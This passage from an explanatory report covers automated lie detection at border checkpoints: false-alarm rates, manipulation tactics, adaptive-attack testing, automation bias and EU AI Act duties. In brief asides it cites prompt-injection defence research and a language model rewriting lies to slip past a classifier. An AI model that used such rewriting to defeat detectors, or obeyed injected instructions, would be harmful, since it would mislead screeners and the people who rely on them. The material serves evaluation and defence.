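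| Experiment | Liars flagged (of 100) | Honest people flagged (of 99,900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk, fake bomb | 49 | 14,500 | 1 in 300 |
| Polygraph, job application | 78 | 30,000 | 1 in 390 |
| Polygraph, theft | 90 | 45,800 | 1 in 510 |

At the kiosk rates, the perfect detector would miss 51 liars and flag 14,500 honest people. Even if only the rate among honest people were uncertain, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from about one in 170 to one in 500. A real detector would do worse because it would also misjudge who used a tactic.

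The warning does carry some information. Choosing travellers at random would find one liar in every 1,000, so a flagged person is more than three times as likely to be lying as the average traveller. How much that helps depends on how common liars are to begin with:

| Liars in the group | Flags that are right (kiosk rates) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 27% |
| 1 in 2 | 77% |

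A flagged person would be more likely to be lying than honest only if liars made up more than about 23% of the group. That might be true of a few suspects in a police investigation, but hardly of passengers in an airport queue. Even in a high-risk group, the calculation may be too favourable, because honest people who know they are under suspicion have more reason to use tactics. If their rate of using tactics doubled to 29%, the share of flagged people who were lying would fall from 27% to 16% in a group with one liar in ten.

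### People who show the same signs without trying

Some honest travellers would set off a warning without using any tactic. Honts and Hodes report that the psychologist David Raskin had seen many innocent people in laboratory studies breathe in ways that examiners would probably take for manipulation.

The National Academies name highly anxious honest people as one group likely to produce false positives, but unusually calm people could also look suspicious. In one experiment the National Academies describe, people with low anxiety showed little change in sweating whether they were guilty or innocent. A system that looked for suppressed responses could mistake this natural calm for manipulation.

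*Assessing Deception in Questionnaire Surveys With Eye-Tracking* summarises research in which high mental load widened the pupils, reduced blinking and lengthened fixations, while fatigue changed the rapid eye movements between fixations. A traveller who is tired after a night flight or struggling to understand the question could therefore differ from the norm on several of these measures.

The National Academies expect drugs such as Valium to be fairly easy to notice because they affect behaviour broadly. But, as with the traveller who fears flying, noticing the effect doesn't reveal why someone took the drug. The experiments on honest people's tactics can't show how often an honest traveller's medication would be mistaken for manipulation, because Otter-Henderson and Honts excluded anyone who needed prescription medicine or was in the care of a psychologist or psychiatrist, and Honts, Amato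 and Gordon excluded people taking medicine for high blood pressure, heart conditions or psychological disorders.

Travellers speaking a second language may pause for longer and use flatter intonation, which could resemble a manipulation tactic, as could a stammer, a tremor or an eye-movement disorder. In the AVATAR trials in Nogales, the kiosk's flags didn't differ significantly by language, but this is only slight reassurance because the flags marked unusual answers rather than manipulation, and the kiosk asked mostly yes-or-no questions. None of the experiments on tactics described here reports separate results for disabled people or second-language speakers, so false alarm rates for these groups could be much higher than average without anyone having noticed.

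Evidence on other groups is also poor. The National Academies cite 1,141 polygraph tests from training classes, in which honest African Americans had significantly more false positives than honest white people. Another analysis, of 375 tests, found no reliable difference in accuracy. Both concern ordinary polygraph errors, but they show why an operator would need to check a warning system's error rates for each group.

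### What an operator could do with a warning

Treating the warning as proof of guilt has the least support, although it has been official practice. Several US agencies told the National Academies that they may treat people they believe are using tactics to distort the test as if they had failed it. Examiners had defended this approach with evidence from their own files. Honts and Hodes describe a review of 100 deceptive cases, which found attempts to distort the test in 90% of the specific-issue examinations. But files on deceptive people can't show how often honest people do the same. Another review looked at cases in which examiners had reported distortion, and only 64% of the people were confirmed to be deceptive.

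Repeating the question takes little effort, and screeners can do it without accusing the traveller of anything. It helps when the cause was momentary, such as a cough or a misheard word. It doesn't help a traveller with a tremor, who will produce the same signal again, and an honest person who used a tactic the first time will probably use it again. A repeated sign is therefore better evidence of a lasting cause, but not necessarily of lying. Repetition also gives a manipulator more practice.

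The operator could instead discard the suspicious signal and score the person on the others. This is reasonable if the reading is unreliable, whatever the cause. But if the remaining signals are weak, a liar could benefit by spoiling the strongest one, so the system should return "inconclusive" when too little usable evidence is left. Researchers can drop difficult cases. For example, a trial of heat-sensing cameras described by the National Academies lost five of its 30 participants because they were uncooperative or caused other problems, but checkpoint staff would still have to decide whether such people may pass.

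Referral makes sense only if the warning finds liars whom the deception detector misses. At iBorderCtrl's published error rates, the detector would miss about 26 of the 100 liars in the earlier example and pass about 75,500 honest travellers. If the use of tactics were unrelated to the detector's score, a warning that detected tactics perfectly would, at the kiosk rates, catch 13 of those 26 liars and refer about 10,900 of the honest travellers the detector had passed. Referring the same number of passed travellers at random would catch about four liars.

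That gain is real, but it depends on a perfect warning, and the examiners in the polygraph experiments did no better than chance. Until someone measures a warning's error rates on people like those at the checkpoint, an operator has no good reason to prefer it to random referral. If staff refer someone because of a warning, "unclear recording" would be a more accurate reason to give the officer than "attempted manipulation".

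## Testing, human review and legal duties

An operator can learn how well a detector resists manipulation only by testing it on people who are trying hard to beat it. Few of the experiments described so far did that. Most participants had little practice and little to lose, and few knew which controls they faced.

### Who should take part in a test

The test should use people who are absent from the training data. In iBorderCtrl's test, that change alone cut accuracy from about 97% to about 75%. Testing on people from the training data has also inflated results in emotion recognition. *CREMA-D* is a collection of videos in which actors speak phrases with set emotions. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that many earlier tests split these videos in a way that leaked information from the training data into the test. Every method the researchers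 re-examined lost accuracy once they removed the leak.

New people from the same experiment are still a fairly easy test, because they share a room, a camera and a type of lie with the people in the training data. The *SVC 2026* competition was a harder test. Entrants trained their systems on courtroom testimony, laboratory recordings and a talk-show game, then had to classify clips from a source they had not trained on. The winner reached 71.4% accuracy, and the next two teams reached 57.6% and 57.2%. The runner-up's F1 score, which is low when a system misses most cases of one kind, was only 7.7%. This suggests that its system gave the same answer for almost every clip. In the previous year's competition, the best team reached 63.4% in one stage and 60.4% in the other, according to *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025). The winning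 result may therefore be real progress, but one team's score is weak evidence, and some of the training data came from a game show, where lying carries no risk of prison.

Researchers can't threaten volunteers with prison, but they can pay them a large bonus for getting through screening and give them time to prepare, as in the airport trial.

The attackers should also know how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which is about image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defenders have fully specified their defence. If the developers then change the defence, the testers have to attack the new version too. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defence is only a sanity check. The paper also treats an informed attack that does no better than an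 uninformed one as a warning sign, because the informed attack was probably badly designed. Even so, many academic evaluations still used non-adaptive attacks when *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) appeared.

Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tests a classifier on a related task, spotting harmful instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. On one set of tests, fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time and adaptive ones 8.0%, so testing with fixed attacks alone would have made the classifier look perfect.

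An adaptive test of a kiosk would involve telling participants what the sensors measure and which controls are in place, letting them practise while seeing their scores, and then giving them a new interview. The testers would need to publish enough detail about the preparation for others to judge how demanding it was, but not enough to teach people how to evade detection.

### What the results should include

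As with liveness checks, testers should report each kind of manipulation separately. They should also report how many people could pass with at least one of the tactics. If three tactics each work for a different 20% of liars, then 60% of liars have a tactic that works for them, even though no single tactic looks very dangerous. That 60% is an upper limit for a first attempt, because a liar may not know which tactic works for them, but practice with feedback would help them find out.

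False positives belong beside false negatives because a detector that flags everyone resists every manipulation. A full test therefore needs four groups:

| | Makes no attempt to change the result | Tries to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive people | Ordinary false negatives | False negatives under manipulation |
| Honest people | Ordinary false positives | False positives among people trying to look honest |

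The effect of manipulation is the difference between the two columns.

A single accuracy figure can't replace these four rates. Pfründer and colleagues' classifier was right 48% of the time after people rewrote stories and 46% of the time after a language model rewrote them, but the errors were different. At an airport, the human rewrites would cause many false alarms. The language model's rewrites would cause few alarms of any kind, because they got nearly all the lies past the classifier and made hardly any true stories look false.

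### What thirty failed attempts show

Suppose 30 people try to beat a detector and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

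Even if all 30 attempts to fool the system fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. If one attempt succeeds, that upper limit rises to about 15%. Three people making ten attempts each don't count as 30 independent attempts, because someone who fails once may fail every time for the same reason. The limit also applies only to attackers and tactics like those in the test.

Testers of a deception detector are unlikely to see a perfect record, since some liars pass without trying. They have to compare liars who try to manipulate the detector with liars who don't, and this takes many more people. Suppose a detector ordinarily misses 25% of liars and manipulation raises this to 35%. The testers would need about 330 liars in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. Twyman's kiosk experiment had about 31 people in each group.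 An experiment of that size can detect a tactic that ruins a detector, but it will usually miss one that lets through one more smuggler in every ten.

### Training on manipulated examples

Developers can harden a classifier through adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attacks to its training data. They then attack the new version and repeat the process. For a classifier of written statements, developers would have a language model rewrite known lies, then label the rewrites as lies.

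They would also have to add true statements rewritten in the same way. Otherwise the classifier could learn to treat rewritten text as deceptive and wrongly flag honest travellers who use a translator or a grammar checker. This risk is realistic because even simple models can detect rewriting. Pfründer and colleagues trained two such models to tell original stories from rewritten ones, and both were right about 80% of the time on stories not used in training. One of them labelled 19% of the original stories as rewritten. At that rate, a manipulation warning based on this model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 people who had written their own statement. Even when a flag was correct, the rewritten statement could still be true.

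No published experiment appears to have used adaptive attackers to test a deception detector hardened in this way. Two experiments on related tasks give an idea of what to expect.

*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) examines detectors of text written with AI. Detectors trained only on ordinary examples became much less accurate when software paraphrased the test texts. Adding once-paraphrased texts to the training data reversed most of this decline, and the detectors also remained effective on texts paraphrased twice. Training on twice-paraphrased texts brought little further improvement.

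*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for models that score texts, for instance to rank search results. Training them to withstand changes to individual words didn't reliably protect them against attackers who inserted extra content. Training against inserted content helped against that attack, but usually helped less against changes to individual words. Paraphrase training had weak, inconsistent and sometimes harmful effects. Still, the hardened models often did their ordinary job at least as well as before, whereas Mousavi's hardened speech models lost some accuracy on clean recordings.

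These findings are mostly consistent. In the experiment on AI-written text, the harder attack was a stronger version of the one in the training data, while in the experiment on text scoring it was a different kind of attack. A deception classifier trained to resist reworded lies might therefore cope with more thorough rewording, but there is little reason to expect it to cope with a smuggler who lies only about what is in the suitcase.

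Deepfake detectors have a similar weakness. In *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026), a detector tested on new collections of video still recognised more than 92% of the real videos in all but one case, but its ability to recognise fakes did not carry over, so fakes from an unfamiliar generator would tend to pass. Harraq's detectors made the opposite error and labelled nearly all the real videos in a new collection as fake. An operator therefore can't assume which kind of error a detector will make in a new setting.

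### Combining models and letting them abstain

A developer can also combine several classifiers. As with combined sensors, this helps only if the classifiers have different weaknesses, which is doubtful when they were trained on the same data.

Tests can easily exaggerate the benefit of a new detection method. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection: Leakage Audits and Tail Robustness* (2026) measured how much a flexible method of combining deepfake detectors gained over a comparison method. The gain was 3.71 percentage points when the training data included other parts of the test collections. It fell to 1.19 points when the researchers excluded each test collection entirely from training, and to 0.28 points, which was indistinguishable from noise, when they also excluded related collections. The 0.28-point gain came mostly from one of three training runs, which differed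 only in their random starting point and gained 0.70, 0.11 and 0.03 points. A developer who did only the run with the largest gain might have reported that the method worked.

The other option is to let the classifier abstain when it is unsure. iBorderCtrl's "unknown" band is a narrow version of this. Abstaining could help against attackers who stop as soon as the verdict changes, because many of their answers will fall just past the threshold. In one of Pfründer's examples, the language model's first rewrite cut the classifier's confidence that a story was a lie from 84% to 50.4%. A classifier that abstained between 30% and 70% would have sent that story, or a slightly better rewrite, to a person. An attacker who could see the scores would keep rewriting until the story scored below 30%. A traveller who never sees a score can't do this as easily, so abstaining would probably help more at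 a checkpoint than in that experiment.

Letting a detector abstain is a control only if the operator then follows up with the person. Testers also have to count the abstentions. If a detector judges 600 of 1,000 people, gets 540 right and abstains on the other 400, it is 90% accurate on the people it judged, but the operator still needs staff for 400 interviews.

### Who gets to see an officer

Human review can catch a successful manipulation only if the person being screened still sees an officer. In the iBorderCtrl pilot everyone still met a border guard, and in the Nogales trials an officer attended every applicant. But Nunamaker and colleagues expected the eventual benefit to come from kiosks that process low-risk people automatically and send only the rest to an officer. According to Biometric Update, SensAI Veritas's Gateway can also work this way.

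When a system automatically clears travellers with low scores, human review can correct false positives but not false negatives. In the earlier example of 1,000 travellers, iBorderCtrl's detector missed 13 of the 50 liars. If manipulation doubled that number to 26, an officer who saw only flagged travellers could catch at most 24 liars, even without making a mistake. The operator may not notice the increase, because its records contain no second assessment of the people it cleared. Referring some of them to officers at random would provide one.

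If everyone meets an officer, the other 26 liars at least face another person. How much this helps depends on how well the officer detects lies and how the score affects the officer's judgement.

### People judging lies without help

Unaided people do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. In *I Told You So!*, participants judged truths more accurately than lies, and it made no significant difference whether they heard a statement, read it or watched it on video.

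People miss lies partly because they don't like to accuse anyone. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans, which are fairly similar to the travel plans a border officer hears about. The writers could earn £2 if someone believed their lie. Other participants each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were lies but called only 19% of them lies. Their judgments were right 46% of the time.

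A border officer can also ask questions. This worked well in the airport trial, but the agents there had training and time that an officer glancing at a tablet lacks. Kleinberg and colleagues add that developers can update a classifier as rewriting gets more sophisticated, so human judges may become the more vulnerable part of the system.

### People judging lies with advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid missed it, from commission errors, in which they follow an aid that is wrong. A smuggler who has manipulated a detector hopes the screener will make an omission error.

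The bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust them, so the drop might be smaller with a system that made early mistakes.

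Lie detection doesn't quite follow this pattern, because people readily overrule a machine that accuses someone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people statements and the verdicts of a fictitious AI. In one version the AI was right 89% of the time and had an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts and then gave their own reached an AUC of only 0.76. In the other version the AI was right 54% of the time, and people didn't significantly improve on it. On a 100-point scale, they moved an accusation about 19 points towards "truthful" on average, but moved a verdict of "truthful" only about 5 points towards "deceptive". They moved accusations further when the AI was more confident.

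Von Schenk's experiment also shows this asymmetry. Her team's algorithm was right 67% of the time. Judges who had no algorithm called 19% of the statements lies. When all the judges were shown the algorithm's prediction, they called 40% of the statements lies if it had labelled them lies, and 13% if it had labelled them truthful. When judges had to pay a small fee to see the prediction, a minority did, and they followed it much more closely, calling 85% of the statements lies if the algorithm had labelled them lies and 6% if it had labelled them truthful.

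The detector's clearances matter most for manipulation. If border officers challenged 13% of the people the detector had passed, choosing them no better than chance, they would catch about three of the 26 missed liars in the example. They would also challenge about 94 of the 718 honest travellers it had passed. This is only a rough guide, because real officers may be more suspicious than people recruited online and can ask a second question. But it doesn't support the idea that an officer's presence makes up for a detector that someone has fooled.

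An operator could have officers record their own judgement before they see the score. The experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used this sequence to try to reduce automation bias. At a border, it would be worthwhile mainly if the officer has evidence other than the traveller's manner.

### Physical searches and document checks

Baggage searches and document checks resist manipulation of a deception detector because they examine the suitcase and the passport rather than the traveller's pulse or tone of voice. Staying calm doesn't hide drugs or a forged passport, so a smuggler who has prepared for the detector still has to defeat the other checks.

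Physical checks protect less against manipulation of the detector if only the travellers it flags are checked. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 smugglers and a search finds the drugs 80% of the time. The detector normally flags 75 of the smugglers, and manipulation cuts this to 40. If staff search only flagged travellers, they catch 60 smugglers without manipulation and 32 with it, a difference of 28. If a scanner checks every bag first and catches half of the smugglers, those 50 are caught whether or not the detector flags them. Searching the flagged travellers among the rest brings the total to 80 without manipulation and 66 with it, a difference of 14.

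The additional check also has to fit the threat. *Overview of U.S. Lie Detection Systems for Airport Security Checkpoints* (Salmanowitz, 2018) describes iBorderCtrl's design, in which low-risk travellers faced minimal checks, while high-risk travellers had their fingerprints and palm veins scanned. Those scans can expose an impostor, but not a courier who travels under his own name with drugs in his bag. A search won't reveal that someone intends to overstay a visa.

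Automation bias can also affect identity checks. Fingerprint examiners work from a list of candidates that software ranks by similarity. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled such lists and found that examiners spent longer on whichever print appeared to be the software's best match. Checks that give a clear answer, such as whether the digital signature on a passport chip is valid, leave less room for this bias.

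Searches take up honest travellers' time and intrude on their privacy, but they usually establish whether the forbidden item is there. A deception score gives an honest person no specific claim to disprove.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies polygraphs "or similar tools" as high-risk when public authorities use them in migration, asylum and border control. The Act permits high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. The European Commission gives two examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*. One system analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an airport interview and gives the border guard a credibility indicator. In the other example, a consulate analyses the voices of visa applicants. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview falls outside this category. Polygraphs are also high-risk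 in law enforcement, as a summary by the consultancy INNOQ shows.

Classifying these tools as high-risk doesn't make them lawful. Recital 60 of the Act describes them as high-risk "insofar as their use is permitted" under other EU and national law. A border agency would still need a legal basis for using one, and would have to comply with data protection law and respect fundamental rights.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure, but developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. An injected video is clearly such an input. A traveller who controls his breathing is a less clear case, because the article refers to unauthorised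 third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and the traveller is the person the system is supposed to measure. Developers would still have to consider him under Article 9, which requires them to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse.

A 2026 amendment may make the cybersecurity duty easier to meet. A high-risk system now counts as satisfying the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that Act (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Good product security protects the data link and the software, but it doesn't show that a detector works against people who have rehearsed their lies.

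Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override a result. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an officer to look at every result, so a system that automatically clears people with low scores could apparently comply.

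For polygraph-like tools as such, the Act generally lets developers assess their own compliance without an outside body. The quality of a manipulation test would depend largely on the developer, unless the buyer insists on an independent test. The Act also allows trials of high-risk systems in real conditions under an agreed plan, which could provide the field data this technology lacks.

### When the duties apply

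These high-risk duties did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that developers need were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new polygraph-like tools |
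| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older systems meant for public authorities |

Under the amendment, the 2030 deadline applies to high-risk systems intended for public authorities only if they were on the market or in use before 2 December 2027. A significant design change after that date ends the extra time. A border agency that installs a new detector in 2028 therefore can't wait until 2030 to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) omits these limits and lists the deadline as applying to public-authority systems in general.

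### Emotion recognition at borders

The Act does not ban emotion recognition at borders, although it is often claimed to. The ban in Article 5 covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere emotion recognition is a high-risk use, and the amendment lists it among the high-risk systems that outside bodies may assess. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, notes that the Act prohibits no AI system in migration and classes four kinds as high-risk, including polygraphs.

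Some of the general bans could still affect a border system. The Service Desk mentions the bans on social scoring and on certain predictions of criminal behaviour. The workplace ban might also apply to products that screen airport staff or airline crews, depending on whether the product infers emotions and how far the safety exception reaches. A company that sells the same software for screening passengers and pilots may face different rules for each use.

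### Practice in the United States

American agencies have tried more of these systems than European agencies have, and the legal limits Salmanowitz discusses come from the Constitution rather than a law on AI. Since 2007 the Transportation Security Administration has trained officers to watch passengers for signs on a checklist, such as excessive throat clearing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the programme as unscientific. The Department of Homeland Security also developed FAST, a system meant to detect harmful intent as people walked through a checkpoint. By 2018 it was on hold, probably in part because its accuracy was only about 70%.

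The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so a court would first have to decide whether reading someone's body with sensors is a search. Facial movements are visible to anyone, but heat patterns in the skin are not. If it is a search, courts may accept it at a checkpoint when the government's need and the programme's effectiveness outweigh the intrusion. Evidence that travellers can easily manipulate a detector would weaken the government's case, so resistance to manipulation could matter in court even if no rule requires testing. A discrimination challenge would be harder, because the traveller would have to prove discriminatory intent as well as effect. Salmanowitz thought a voluntary system like iBorderCtrl might survive these challenges.

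The US government is now spending money on personnel screening. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military courts, and Defense News quotes the Court's finding that there was "simply no consensus" that such evidence is reliable. The Pentagon still uses the polygraph to vet its staff, and an official told the outlet that a human investigator remains essential in the modernised version. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents people in security clearance disputes, worries about what that investigator will see. A polygraph records the body's responses and leaves the examiner to form an opinion, but an AI system would present one already formed.
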